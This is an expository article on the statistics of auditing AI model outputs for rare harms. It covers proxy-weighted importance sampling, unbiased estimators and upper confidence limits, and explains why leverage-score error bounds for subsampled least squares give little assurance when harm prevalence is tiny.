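# Auditing model outputs with a cheap proxy score: what least-squares sampling theory guarantees, and where it fails for rare harms

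## What is a proxy-weighted audit, and what is it meant to find out?

In an audit of model outputs, an auditor examines a sample of what an AI model has produced to learn about all of it. The *pool* is the full set of outputs, such as every answer a chatbot gave last month, and N is its size. Examining one output yields an *audit label* y, which is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. Each label takes a trained reviewer's time or a slow procedure that stands in for the reviewer, so the auditor can obtain only a limited number of labels, n, called the *budget*. If T of the N outputs are harmful, the *prevalence* of harm is p = T/N.

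Audit budgets are tiny compared with the pools of outputs to be audited. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). OpenAI drew on at least about 200,000 conversations per model to estimate how often its models showed 19 kinds of misaligned or unsafe behaviour in production. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook's classifiers score billions of posts and other items, while reviewers supply only about a thousand new labels a day for each group of policies.

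Harmful outputs are usually rare in such pools, but at this scale they still occur. A model that has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query, and gets a million queries a day, produces about one harmful output a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and also reports a test of 313 harmful requests on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The model complied with 1.6% of them on a single try, and with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. The paper's method generates new outputs to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave on a given query, whereas a pool audit estimates how many existing outputs are harmful.

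A *proxy score* is an easily computed number that the auditor has for every output before the audit starts, such as a small classifier's estimate of how likely the output is to be harmful. A proxy-weighted audit uses this score to set each output's chance of being examined, so that suspicious outputs are examined more often, and then reweights the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. Some social media platforms already sample posts this way. Statisticians use the same method to fit a regression on a fraction of the data, often with sampling chances based on *leverage scores*, which measure how much each row of data can influence the fit. The regression method has proven error bounds, but those bounds do not by themselves justify the audit.

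The auditor cannot add up the scores instead of collecting labels. Torabi and colleagues explain that uncalibrated scores are good enough for removing the most obvious violations, but even a small systematic error in them grows large when extrapolated over billions of items.

### An example pool

The worked figures from here on all use one invented pool of a million outputs, and the auditor has a budget of 5,000 labels. The proxy simply flags an output or doesn't.

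| Group | Outputs | Harmful | Share harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 99 | 0.01% |
| Whole pool | 1,000,000 | 1,099 | about 0.11% |

The auditor knows the group sizes but not the figures in the two columns to their right. This is a very good proxy by ordinary standards. A flagged output is a thousand times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, and 91% of harmful outputs are flagged. But there are nine times as many flagged outputs as harmful ones, and 99 harmful outputs are not flagged.

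### Three aims that need different samples

An auditor who wants to find as many harmful outputs as possible, perhaps to trace what caused them, should use the whole budget on the flagged group. The auditor would find about 500 harmful outputs by auditing 5,000 different flagged ones, but would learn nothing about the 990,000 unflagged outputs.

In explaining why it tracks prevalence, Facebook lists four reasons people see harmful posts, one of which is that nobody detected or reported the post. To include such cases in a prevalence estimate, an audit must label some outputs that look harmless, and most of those labels will be 0.

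The remaining aim is to state, with a given confidence, an upper limit on prevalence. This is often the realistic goal when harm is very rare. For policies that between one item in 10,000 and one in 100,000 violates, Torabi and colleagues report that on many days reviewers find no violations among the items they label, even when those items are chosen carefully. A point estimate means little on such days, so the company reports the upper end of its uncertainty range instead. The limit for the whole pool is only as tight as the limit for its least examined part, so confirming many cases in the flagged group does little to tighten it.

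*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) formally distinguishes finding targets from estimating how many there are. Active search aims to find as many targets as possible, while active surveying aims to minimize the remaining variance in the investigator's belief about the total number in the set. With one label left, a searcher should choose the item most likely to be a target. A surveyor should choose the item whose label will, on average, leave the least uncertainty about the total, which is the item whose chance of being a target is closest to one half if the labels are independent. In that case, an output that is 99% likely to be harmful is an excellent last choice for a searcher, but labeling it would barely reduce a surveyor's uncertainty.

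In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) separated "failure search" from "risk estimation" and tried both on a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. With random starting positions, it took about 110,000 episodes to see one fall. Using a learned predictor of failure to pick the starting positions cut that to about 33 (both figures are medians over five trained agents). A fall found this way proves that falls happen but not how often, so the researchers needed a separate, reweighted procedure to estimate the rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) keeps the same separation for language models, ranking prompts for deeper testing without first estimating how often each one fails.

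Proxy-weighted audits are mainly a tool for the estimation problem. They borrow the searcher's preference for suspicious outputs and then correct for it.

### How reweighting corrects for a tilted sample

A tilted sample gives the wrong answer without a correction, however large it is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes how this can happen when the proxy is a model's own confidence. Heavy auditing of low-confidence outputs can leave errors among the confident ones underrepresented. The auditor may use confidence to guide the sampling, but the estimate must account for how the sample was drawn.

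A pool of five outputs, A to E, shows how the correction works. Their proxy scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 2. Dividing each score by 2 gives *draw probabilities*, written q, that sum to 1. Only A and B are harmful, so the number of harmful outputs, T, is 2.

| Output | Proxy score | Draw probability q | Label y | y/q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
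| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of one label, the audit draws a harmful output 70% of the time, although only 40% of the pool is harmful, so the raw share of harmful outputs in the sample is too high on average. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing the label by the draw probability and using the result as an estimate of T. The estimate is 2.5 if A is drawn, 3.33 if B is drawn, and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 3.33 = 1 + 1 = 2, the true total. Output A is drawn more often than B but counts for less each time, and the two effects cancel exactly.

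The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over all the samples the auditor might have drawn, but any single estimate can be far from the true value. In this example, a single draw always gives 0, 2.5 or 3.33, none of which is the right answer.

With n draws the auditor averages the n results. Survey statisticians call this the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator:

T̂ = (1/n) × Σ y/q, summed over the n draws

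T̂ is the estimated total, and T̂/N is the estimated prevalence. Each label enters the sum multiplied by 1/(nq), its *importance weight*. The proof that T̂ is unbiased takes two lines:

Average of y/q over one draw = Σ q × (y/q) = Σ y = T, summed over the pool.

Average of T̂ = (1/n) × (T + T + … + T) = T.

The proof holds even if the proxy is poor. It requires only that every harmful output have a nonzero probability of being drawn, because an output that can never be drawn is left out of the estimate. In the example pool, an auditor who drew only from the flagged group would get an estimate that averages 1,000, which is 9% too low, and more labels from the same group would not correct this. Uesato and colleagues note that a bad failure predictor makes the estimate less efficient but leaves it correct on average, as long as the predictor's values stay away from zero.

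Efficiency is where the proxy matters, and the variance of the estimate measures it:

Var(T̂) = (1/n) × (Σ y²/q − T²), with the sum over the whole pool

Since y is either 0 or 1, harmless outputs contribute nothing to the sum and each harmful one contributes 1/q, so the variance depends only on the draw probabilities of the harmful outputs. In the five-output pool with a single draw, the variance is 2.5 + 3.33 − 4 = 1.83. Without the proxy, equal draw probabilities of 0.2 would give 5 + 5 − 4 = 6, so the proxy reduces the variance considerably. But if the second harmful output had been D instead of B, the variance under the same proxy would be 2.5 + 10 − 4 = 8.5, which is higher than without the proxy. The estimate would be unbiased in all three cases.

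Hansen and Hurwitz introduced the method, sampling with unequal probabilities, in 1943 to make survey estimates more accurate (Henderson, 2006). In its classic uses, the probabilities are based on size. Penn State's course notes *Unequal Probability Sampling* work through an example with three farms that grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat and have draw probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. With two draws, the estimate averages 42, the true total, and has a variance of 34.67. With equal probabilities, the variance would be 291. The variance is lower because the draw probabilities are nearly proportional to the harvests. If each probability q were exactly proportional to the harvest y, every draw would give the same value of y/q and the variance would be zero, but setting q that way would require already knowing the labels.

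Hansen and Hurwitz sampled with replacement, so the same output could be drawn more than once. Auditors would rather not label the same output twice. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson extended the method to sampling without replacement. Their estimator adds up y/π over the distinct outputs in the sample, where π is the probability that an output is included in the sample. This estimator is also unbiased. However, estimating its variance requires the joint inclusion probability for every pair of sampled outputs, which Henderson calls typically problematic to calculate.

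When the sample is a small part of the pool, π is close to nq and the two estimators nearly agree. All the figures below assume draws with replacement, because the formulas are simpler. This assumption is mostly harmless and tends to be cautious, since repeated draws waste some of the budget. In 5,000 equal-probability draws from a million outputs, only about a dozen are repeats. The assumption matters more when the draws are concentrated in a small group. If all 5,000 draws came from the 10,000 flagged outputs, about 500 would land on harmful outputs, but they would cover only about 393 different ones.

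### The baseline: a uniform audit

A *uniform audit* ignores the proxy and draws every output with the same probability, 1/N. Using a proxy is worthwhile only if it improves on this baseline.

In the example pool, 5,000 uniform draws find about 5.5 harmful outputs on average, of which 5 come from the flagged group and half of one from the unflagged. Each find has an importance weight of 200, so an audit that finds five estimates the total at 1,000, and an audit that finds six puts it at 1,200. The variance formula gives

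Var(T̂) = (1/5,000) × (1,000,000 × 1,099 − 1,099²) ≈ 219,600

and its square root, the *standard error*, is about 469. That is 43% of the true total of 1,099. Roughly one such audit in eleven would find two harmful outputs or fewer, and so estimate the total at 400 or less. About one in ten would find nine or more and put it at 1,800 or above.

When harm is rare, the standard error as a fraction of the total is very nearly one over the square root of the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. Here that is 1/√5.5, or 43%. The roughly 4,994 harmless outputs in the sample add almost nothing to the precision. The size of the pool doesn't matter either, since 5,000 labels from a pool of a billion with the same prevalence would give the same relative error. To reduce that error to 10%, the auditor would have to find about 100 harmful outputs, which at this prevalence takes about 91,000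 labels, eighteen times the budget.

A uniform audit may also find no harm. The estimate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, even though the auditor is still uncertain about the prevalence. The auditor can instead use the *rule of three*, which gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit on prevalence when n uniform draws turn up no harm. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that all n draws miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. If the prevalence were any higher, a sample with no harm would occur less than 5% of the time.

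Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons reporting operations with no complications to use the rule. They credit the rule to Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that no trial participant had, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes.

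If 5,000 labels include no harmful outputs, the upper limit on prevalence is 0.06%, or 600 harmful outputs in a million. The example pool has more than that, so a uniform audit that found none would be misleading, but this would happen only about 0.4% of the time. To put prevalence below one in 100,000 by this rule, an auditor needs 300,000 labels with no harmful outputs. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues note that it takes at least 100 million miles of test driving to be reasonably confident that a self-driving car crashes less than once in 100 million miles.

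The rule applies only to the group of outputs that the auditor sampled uniformly. If the auditor used all 5,000 labels on the unflagged group and found no harmful outputs, the upper limit would be 3/5,000 of 990,000, or 594 harmful outputs in that group. This result has a chance of about 61%, and it would let the auditor rule out only totals above 594, which is six times the true number of 99.

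## What do the error bounds for subsampled least squares guarantee?

Least squares regression fits a linear formula to data by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The task resembles an audit when an analyst already knows several numbers, called *features*, for every row of a large table, but getting each row's label takes extra work. In *Modern Subsampling Methods for Large-Scale Least Squares Regression*, Li and Meng (2021) give the example of soil quality, where remote sensing supplies features for every site but each label requires a soil sample. In *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression*, Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the temperature at the middle of a heated rod as the label, and obtaining each one requires solving a differential equation numerically. The error bounds in this field give the number of labels the analyst needs to get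 almost the same fit as with all of them.

As before, N is the number of rows and n is the number of labels the analyst buys. Row i has d features, xᵢ, and a label, yᵢ, and X is the table of all the features. A list of d coefficients, θ, gives row i the fitted value xᵢ·θ, which is the sum of each feature times its coefficient. The list of all N fitted values, Xθ, is a *fitted vector*. The squared length of a list v, written ‖v‖², is the sum of its squared entries.

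If every label were available, the analyst would choose the coefficients θ* that minimize ‖y − Xθ‖². The *residual*, r = y − Xθ*, is the part of the labels that this fit leaves unexplained. It is orthogonal to every feature, meaning that for each feature, the row-by-row products of r and that feature sum to zero. If the sum were not zero, a small change in that feature's coefficient would reduce the error.

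Fitting the formula to a uniform sample of rows often works, but it can fail badly when a few rows matter much more than the rest. Li and Meng scattered 1,000 points around a straight line, with some far out to the sides. A fit to all the points came close to the line, but a fit to ten uniformly chosen points was far off. The worst case is a row whose features are orthogonal to those of every other row. Only that row carries information about its direction, so the sample has to include it, and a uniform sample would need about as many labels as there are rows to be sure of including it.

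### Leverage scores

The *leverage score* of a row measures how much the row can matter to the fit. One definition is a quadratic form in the row's features:

ℓᵢ = xᵢᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ

An equivalent definition is the largest share of a fitted vector's squared length that row i can carry:

ℓᵢ = the maximum over θ of (xᵢ·θ)² / ‖Xθ‖²

A row has a leverage score near 1 if some choice of coefficients gives a large fitted value at that row and values near zero at all the others. *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* (Shimizu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes such rows as more "exceptional".

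We can show that the definitions agree by replacing the d features with d orthogonal combinations of them, each of length 1, which form a new table U with rows uᵢ. The set of possible fitted vectors stays the same, and the quadratic form becomes ‖uᵢ‖². Any fitted vector is Uc for some list c, with squared length ‖c‖² and value uᵢ·c at row i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (uᵢ·c)² is at most ‖uᵢ‖² × ‖c‖², with equality when c = uᵢ. The largest possible share is therefore ‖uᵢ‖².

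The leverage scores sum to d, because summing ‖uᵢ‖² over all rows adds up every squared entry of U, and the squared entries in each of U's d columns sum to 1. (If some features duplicate others, the sum is the number of independent features.) In a pool of a million rows with ten features, the scores sum to 10, so at most ten rows can have a score of 1 and most rows must have tiny scores.

For example, a straight-line fit to five rows has two features, a constant 1 and a number x. Each row's leverage score is 1/N plus the row's share of the squared deviations of x from its mean. Here the mean is 6 and the squared deviations sum to 250.

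| x | Squared deviation from the mean | Leverage score | Score ÷ 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.264 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.236 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.216 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 196 | 0.984 | 0.492 |

The scores sum to 2, and the outlying row at x = 20 has almost half of the total. This is because the line 0.056x − 0.136 has values between −0.08 and 0.09 at the first four rows but 0.984 at x = 20, so that row accounts for 98.4% of the squared length. Raising a row's label by 1 raises the fitted value at that row by exactly its leverage score, so a line fitted to these five rows will pass close to whatever label the outlying row has.

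Neither definition uses the labels. Leverage measures how much a row's label could affect the fit, not what the label is likely to be.

### The sampling algorithm

The standard method, which *Randomized algorithms for matrices and data* (2011) sets out in essentially this form, has five steps.

1. Compute the leverage score of every row from the features.
2. Draw n rows independently, with replacement, giving row i the draw probability qᵢ = ℓᵢ/d. These probabilities sum to 1 because the scores sum to d.
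3. Buy the labels of the drawn rows.
4. Give each drawn row the weight 1/(nqᵢ).
5. Choose the coefficients that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors over the drawn rows. Call them θ̃.

The weight in step 4 is the importance weight of the proxy-weighted audit. It serves the same purpose here, making the weighted error in the sample equal the full error on average for any fixed coefficients. Gajjar and colleagues point out that because the draw probabilities depend only on the features, the analyst can choose all the rows in advance and order the labels in parallel.

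Suppose the five rows have labels 2, 1, 2, 5 and 20. The best line is y = x, the residual is (1, −1, −1, 1, 0), and its squared length is 4. The table shows the analyst's results for three possible samples of three draws each.

| Rows drawn (by x) | Fitted line | Squared distance from the best fitted vector | Distance ÷ squared residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 20 | 0.992x − 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
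| 1, 4, 20 | 0.946x + 1.14 | 4.07 | 1.02 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3 − x | 1,405 | 351 |

The last sample omits the outlying row, and its fitted slope has the wrong sign. Three leverage-weighted draws miss that row 13% of the time, compared with 51% for three uniform draws. The second sample includes the outlying row, but by chance it also includes two rows whose labels lie above the best line. Leverage sampling does not prevent this, and only more labels will make it less likely.

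### The guarantee

The last column of that table is the quantity that the theorem bounds. For any accuracy ε below 1, the algorithm's coefficients satisfy

‖Xθ̃ − Xθ*‖² ≤ ε × ‖y − Xθ*‖²

with a fixed high probability, provided that the analyst buys O(d log d + d/ε) labels. The notation O(…) means "at most a constant times". On the left is the squared distance between the algorithm's fitted values and the best fitted values, over all N rows, including those whose labels the analyst never saw. On the right is ε times the squared residual.

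There is an equivalent statement about total error. Because the residual is orthogonal to every fitted vector, the two squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

‖y − Xθ̃‖² = ‖y − Xθ*‖² + ‖Xθ̃ − Xθ*‖²

The algorithm's total squared error is therefore at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible error.

The number of labels required does not depend on the size of the pool. *Sharpened Error Bounds for Random Sampling Based ℓ2 Regression* (Wang, 2014) describes how successive analyses lowered this number. An early analysis needed on the order of d²/ε² labels, and a later one needed d log d/ε². Ignoring constants, ten features and ε = 0.1 would take 10,000 labels under the first bound, about 2,300 under the second and about 120 under the current one. However, the constants are not small. Wang's own short proof requires at least 400d/ε labels, or 40,000 in this example, for a success probability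 of 0.8.

The theorem does not require the labels to follow a linear formula, even approximately, or the errors to be random, independent or of similar size. An adversary who knows the features and the algorithm could choose the labels, as long as they do so without knowing which rows the analyst will draw. The probability in the theorem comes only from that draw. Shimizu and colleagues contrast this "agnostic" setting with classical experimental design, which assumes that the labels equal a linear formula plus independent noise.

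Because the guarantee assumes so little, its error bound is relative to the residual. If the labels follow a linear formula exactly, the residual is zero and the algorithm must recover the formula exactly, which it does once the sample covers every direction. If the features explain little of the variation in the labels, the bound is ε times a large number, and the fitted values may be far from the best ones and still satisfy it. The guarantee also applies to fitted values, and accurate fitted values do not guarantee an accurate count of harmful outputs.

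The guarantee requires choosing rows at random. If the analyst picked rows by a fixed rule, all of the error could be in those rows, and the analyst would have no way to tell. The same argument shows that no deterministic method that looks at only a small part of the labels can give this guarantee, however it uses the features. Shimizu and colleagues credit the argument to Chen and Price (2017), in *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*.

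### Why it holds

Both parts of the proof use the draw probabilities through the ratio ℓᵢ/qᵢ, a row's leverage score divided by its draw probability. Under leverage sampling, this ratio equals d for every row. No other probabilities give a lower maximum ratio, because the ratio's average over a draw is always Σ ℓᵢ = d, and its maximum cannot be below its average.

**The sample approximately preserves the length of every fitted vector.** Each draw of a row uᵢ from the table U contributes the d × d matrix uᵢuᵢᵀ/qᵢ, which averages to the identity matrix over all possible draws. If the average over the n actual draws is close to the identity, then the weighted squared length of every fitted vector in the sample is close to its true squared length. Chen and Price require the two to agree within 25% for all fitted vectors at once. The draw probabilities limit how far a single draw can shift the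 average to at most (ℓᵢ/qᵢ)/n, which is d/n under leverage sampling. The matrix Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of random matrices, uses this limit to bound the chance of failure by about 2d × e^(−n/(48d)). Keeping that chance below a fixed level takes on the order of d log d labels.

This step doesn't use labels, so before buying any, the analyst can draw the rows, check from their features whether the sample preserves lengths, and draw again if it does not. Chen and Price build this check into their method.

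**The sampled residual stays nearly orthogonal to the features.** In the full data, Σ uᵢrᵢ = 0. The sample replaces this sum with

g = (1/n) × Σ uᵢrᵢ/qᵢ, summed over the n draws

which is zero on average but not in any particular sample. Its average squared length is

(1/n) × Σ (ℓᵢ/qᵢ) × rᵢ² = (d/n) × ‖r‖²

with the sum on the left over all rows. In this step, the draw probabilities make the ratio ℓᵢ/qᵢ the same for every row, so it doesn't matter where the residual is large. An adversary gains nothing by concentrating the error in particular rows. With uniform draws, by contrast, the ratio would be N × ℓᵢ, and error on a high-leverage row could distort the fit badly. Since the average squared length is d/n times the squared residual, on the order of d/ε labels bring it down to ε times the squared residual. No logarithm appears, because this step concerns a single vector and not all fitted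 vectors at once.

The difference between the algorithm's fitted vector and the best one is Uz, where z solves Mz = g and M is the average matrix from the first part. If M is within 25% of the identity, then ‖z‖ is at most 4/3 of ‖g‖, so the error is small because g is small.

In the example audit, with 5,000 labels, ten features and ε = 0.1, these two bounds imply that the first part fails with probability at most 0.06% and the second with probability at most 3.6%. The second figure uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average. So 5,000 labels are enough to come within 10% of the smallest possible squared error with probability at least 96%, whether the pool has a million rows or a billion. Wang's figure of 40,000 is higher because that proof uses looser steps, not because so many labels are needed.

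The argument also applies when rows are not drawn in proportion to their leverage scores. Chen and Price show that O(K log d + K/ε) labels suffice for any draw probabilities, where K is the largest value of ℓᵢ/qᵢ in the pool. For uniform draws, K is N times the highest leverage score. If all the scores are about equal, K is close to d and a uniform sample is as good as a leverage sample. If any row has a score of 1, K equals N and the bound is no better than labeling every row.

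### How few labels could suffice

The d log d term comes from drawing rows independently. Suppose the features only record which of ten groups a row belongs to, so that the fit consists of ten group averages. The leverage scores in each group sum to 1, so a draw by leverage score is equally likely to land in any of the ten groups. The fit needs at least one row from each group, and covering all ten takes about 29 independent draws on average because many draws land in groups already covered (the coupon collector problem). With d groups, this number grows like d log d for large d. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) notes that this growth is a property of independent sampling and not of the regression problem.

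Chen and Price removed the term and reduced the requirement to O(d/ε). Their method draws rows one at a time and adjusts the probabilities and weights after each draw to cover all directions evenly. The draws had to be dependent enough to avoid duplicates but random enough that an adversary could not predict where to put the errors. An earlier deterministic method achieved even coverage with few rows, but an adversary could predict which rows it would choose.

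Chen and Price also proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. In their hard case, the labels are a linear function plus random noise, and the analyst must identify the right function among at least 2^(0.7d) well-separated candidates. That takes at least 0.4d units of information. With noise of variance 1/ε, each label provides at most ε/2 units, so the analyst needs at least 0.8d/ε labels. The noise in this case is ordinary and well-behaved, so the limit does not depend on adversarial labels. They revised the paper in August 2026, correcting several theorem statements after checking the calculations with Anthropic's model Claude.

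The improvement seems to be mostly theoretical. In initial experiments, Shimizu and colleagues found that Chen and Price's algorithm did no better than independent leverage sampling, and they suspect that large constants are the reason. Their own method also selects each row with probability proportional to its leverage, but it chooses between rows with similar features, so the sample rarely includes near-duplicates. On test problems from physics and chemistry, it reached the same accuracy as independent leverage sampling with up to 50% fewer labels. In general, they proved only the d log d + d/ε bound for it, but for fitting polynomials in one variable they proved O(d/ε).

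### Fits with constraints

Analysts often want to restrict the coefficients, for example by keeping them within given limits or keeping all fitted values between 0 and 1. The comparison is then with the best fit that obeys the restriction, and the orthogonality the basic proof relies on may no longer hold. Under earlier theory, any restriction required O(d log d/ε²) labels. In November 2026, Gajjar and colleagues showed that the number of labels needed depends on whether the set of allowed coefficients is *convex*, meaning that every mixture of two allowed choices is also allowed.

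For convex sets, O(d log d + d/ε) labels suffice, as in the unrestricted problem. The method runs ordinary leverage sampling without the restriction, then moves to the nearest fitted vector that the restriction allows. This last step uses only the features, so it needs no further labels.

Without convexity, the factor 1/ε² is unavoidable in the worst case. The proof requires each coefficient to be −1 or 1 and gives each one many rows. Each row's label is also −1 or 1, chosen at random with a slight bias toward one value, and all rows for the same coefficient share that bias. If the bias is about ε, choosing the wrong sign raises the squared error by a fraction of about ε, and detecting the bias takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. An unrestricted fit would avoid the problem by choosing a coefficient near zero, where the wrong sign raises the error by a fraction of only about ε². The lower bound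 of order d/ε² applies even to methods that choose each new row after seeing the earlier labels. It does not show that every nonconvex restriction requires this many labels.

Gajjar and colleagues also changed the scores. If a restriction already tightly limits some directions, labels that inform only those directions are partly redundant. Their modified leverage scores are smaller in such directions. The sum of these scores, which they call an effective dimension, replaces d in the main terms of the bound and can be much smaller than d. They tested the method on the heated rod, with 35 features and 120 trials. With 35 labels, its median squared error was 1.24 times the best possible, compared with 1.33 for uniform sampling, the best of the older methods. Uniform sampling beat ordinary leverage sampling at this very small budget, which doesn't contradict the theorems because their guarantees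 require far more than 35 labels for 35 features.

### When the scores are only approximate

Computing exact leverage scores takes on the order of N × d² operations, about as much as solving the full regression. Much of the literature aims to save computing time, so it uses approximate scores. When labels are the main expense, exact scores are usually practical to compute. A million rows with ten features need about 100 million operations, which is trivial for a modern computer. Results on approximate scores still matter to an auditor because they show how far the draw probabilities can differ from leverage before the guarantee fails.

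The condition in *Revisiting Approximate Leverage Score Sketching for Matrix Least Squares* (2022) is that every row's draw probability satisfies

qᵢ ≥ β × ℓᵢ/d

for some β between 0 and 1. A value of β = 0.5 means that no row has less than half of its proper draw probability. The ratio ℓᵢ/qᵢ is then at most d/β, and since both parts of the proof depend on the probabilities only through this ratio, the label requirement rises by a factor of 1/β. *Toeplitz Least Squares Problems, Fast Algorithms and Big Data* (2021) describes this as a trade between speed and accuracy.

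The condition sets no upper limit on any qᵢ. *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2014) proves the corresponding result for overestimates. If every estimated score is at least as high as the true one, sampling by the estimates still preserves the length of every fitted vector, but the number of rows needed, and so the budget used, grows with the sum of the estimates.

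For a single row, understating the leverage score can do much more harm than overstating it. A leverage score cannot exceed 1, so overstating one row's score adds at most 1 to the total. With ten features, that raises the total from 10 to at most 11 and the label requirement by at most 10%. Understating one row's score tenfold can raise the requirement almost tenfold, even if the scores of the other 999,999 rows are exact. Overstating many scores at once can raise the requirement just as much, because the draw probabilities must sum to 1 and the remaining rows are therefore drawn less often. In the extreme case, setting every score to 1 results in uniform sampling.

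Cohen and colleagues use this tolerance to estimate the scores with less computation. They take a uniform sample of m rows, compute every row's leverage relative to that sample, and give a score of 1 to any row that points in a direction missing from the sample. The estimates are always overestimates, and on average they sum to at most Nd/m. With a million rows, ten features and a uniform sample of 100,000 rows, that bound is 100, ten times the true total. Resampling with these estimates and repeating the calculation lowers the total.

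If a row with a positive leverage score has zero probability of being drawn, β is zero and the guarantee fails no matter how many labels are collected. Very small probabilities are nearly as bad, which is one reason to spend part of the budget on uniform draws.

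## Do those bounds justify an audit sample when harm is rare?

The bounds mostly do not justify an audit sample when harm is rare. The theorem applies to an audit because it allows any labels, including 0 and 1. But it limits the error relative to the residual, and when harm is rare the residual is very large compared with the number the auditor wants. Leverage scores also depend only on the features, so they don't capture the connection to the labels that makes a proxy score useful.

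### Prevalence as a regression with one feature

The simplest regression that estimates prevalence has a single feature, equal to 1 for every output. It fits one number, θ, and the value that minimizes the squared error is the average label, p. Every output has a leverage score of 1/N, so leverage sampling is the same as a uniform audit, which draws all outputs with the same probability and estimates p as the share of harmful outputs in the sample.

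The squared residual is Np(1 − p), so the guarantee becomes

N(θ̃ − p)² ≤ ε × Np(1 − p)

Dividing by Np² and taking square roots gives the relative error in prevalence:

|θ̃ − p| / p ≤ √(ε(1 − p)/p)

*Lectures on Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2017) gives a more general result that leads to the same formula. It bounds the relative error of the coefficients in terms of γ², the share of the labels' squared length that the best fit captures. The lectures call it reasonable to assume that this share is not tiny, since a regression that captures almost nothing is rarely of practical interest. When the only feature is a constant, γ² equals p, which is 0.11% in the example pool.

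In that pool (1 − p)/p is about 909, which gives these figures:

| ε | Largest relative error in prevalence | Labels needed (1/ε) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 953% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 301% | 100 |
| 0.0011 | 100% | 909 |
| 0.0002 | 43% | 5,000 |
| 0.000044 | 20% | 22,700 |

The last column sets the constants in the theorem to one. This is exact for the average squared error here, because the share of harmful outputs in n uniform draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A uniform audit with 22,700 labels therefore has a standard error of 20% of the true harm rate. Estimating that rate to within 20% in 95% of audits would take about 87,000 labels.

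An ε of 0.1 may be fine for a regression, but it allows an estimate of more than ten times the true prevalence. An auditor who labeled nothing and reported no harm would also easily stay within that tolerance. That report's squared error is 1,099, one for each harmful output, which is only 0.11% above the smallest possible value of 1,097.8, so squared error over the whole pool hardly depends on whether the auditor has noticed the harm.

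### Adding the proxy's flag as a feature

The calculation above does not use the proxy. We can add the flag as a second feature, equal to 1 for flagged outputs and 0 for the rest. The best fit then assigns each group its own share of harmful outputs, which is 10% for flagged outputs and 0.01% for the rest. Each output's leverage score is one divided by the size of its group.

| Group | Leverage score of each output | Draw probability of each output | Expected draws out of 5,000 |
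| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1/10,000 | 1/20,000 | 2,500 |
| Unflagged | 1/990,000 | 1/1,980,000 | 2,500 |

Each group gets half of the draws, although the flagged group is only 1% of the pool. The variance formula for the reweighted total gives

Var(T̂) = (1/5,000) × (1,000 × 20,000 + 99 × 1,980,000 − 1,099²) ≈ 43,000

The standard error is about 207, or 19% of the true total, compared with 43% for the uniform audit. This is a real improvement. (The 19% does hide a lopsided distribution. About 78% of such audits find no harm in the unflagged group and give an estimate somewhere near 1,000, and each unflagged find adds 396.)

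But the theorem does not predict the improvement. Because one of the features is a constant, the fitted values of the best fit sum to exactly T, so the auditor can estimate T by summing the fitted values from the sample. An error in the fitted vector changes that sum by at most √N times the length of the error. With d = 2, n = 5,000 and the constants again set to one, ε is 0.0004, and the squared residual is about 999. The bound on the error in the total is therefore

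√(1,000,000 × 0.0004 × 999) ≈ 632

or 58% of the true total. That is three times the actual standard error, and worse than the 43% for an audit that ignores the proxy.

The bound is loose because it covers the worst way of distributing the error over the pool. A given squared error changes the total most when every output's fitted value is off by the same amount in the same direction. Here, about 90% of the expected squared error is in the flagged group, which has few outputs, so it has little effect on the total. The typical error is 0.6 percentage points in the flagged group's rate and 0.02 points in the unflagged group's. Multiplied by the group sizes, these come to 60 and 198 harmful outputs, so the unflagged group's error affects the total more even though its rate is off by less.

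The typical error in the fitted values is about 6% of the length of the best fitted vector, because nearly all of that length comes from the flagged group. This is accurate enough for an analyst who wants to predict labels, but it leaves the count of harmful outputs uncertain by 19%.

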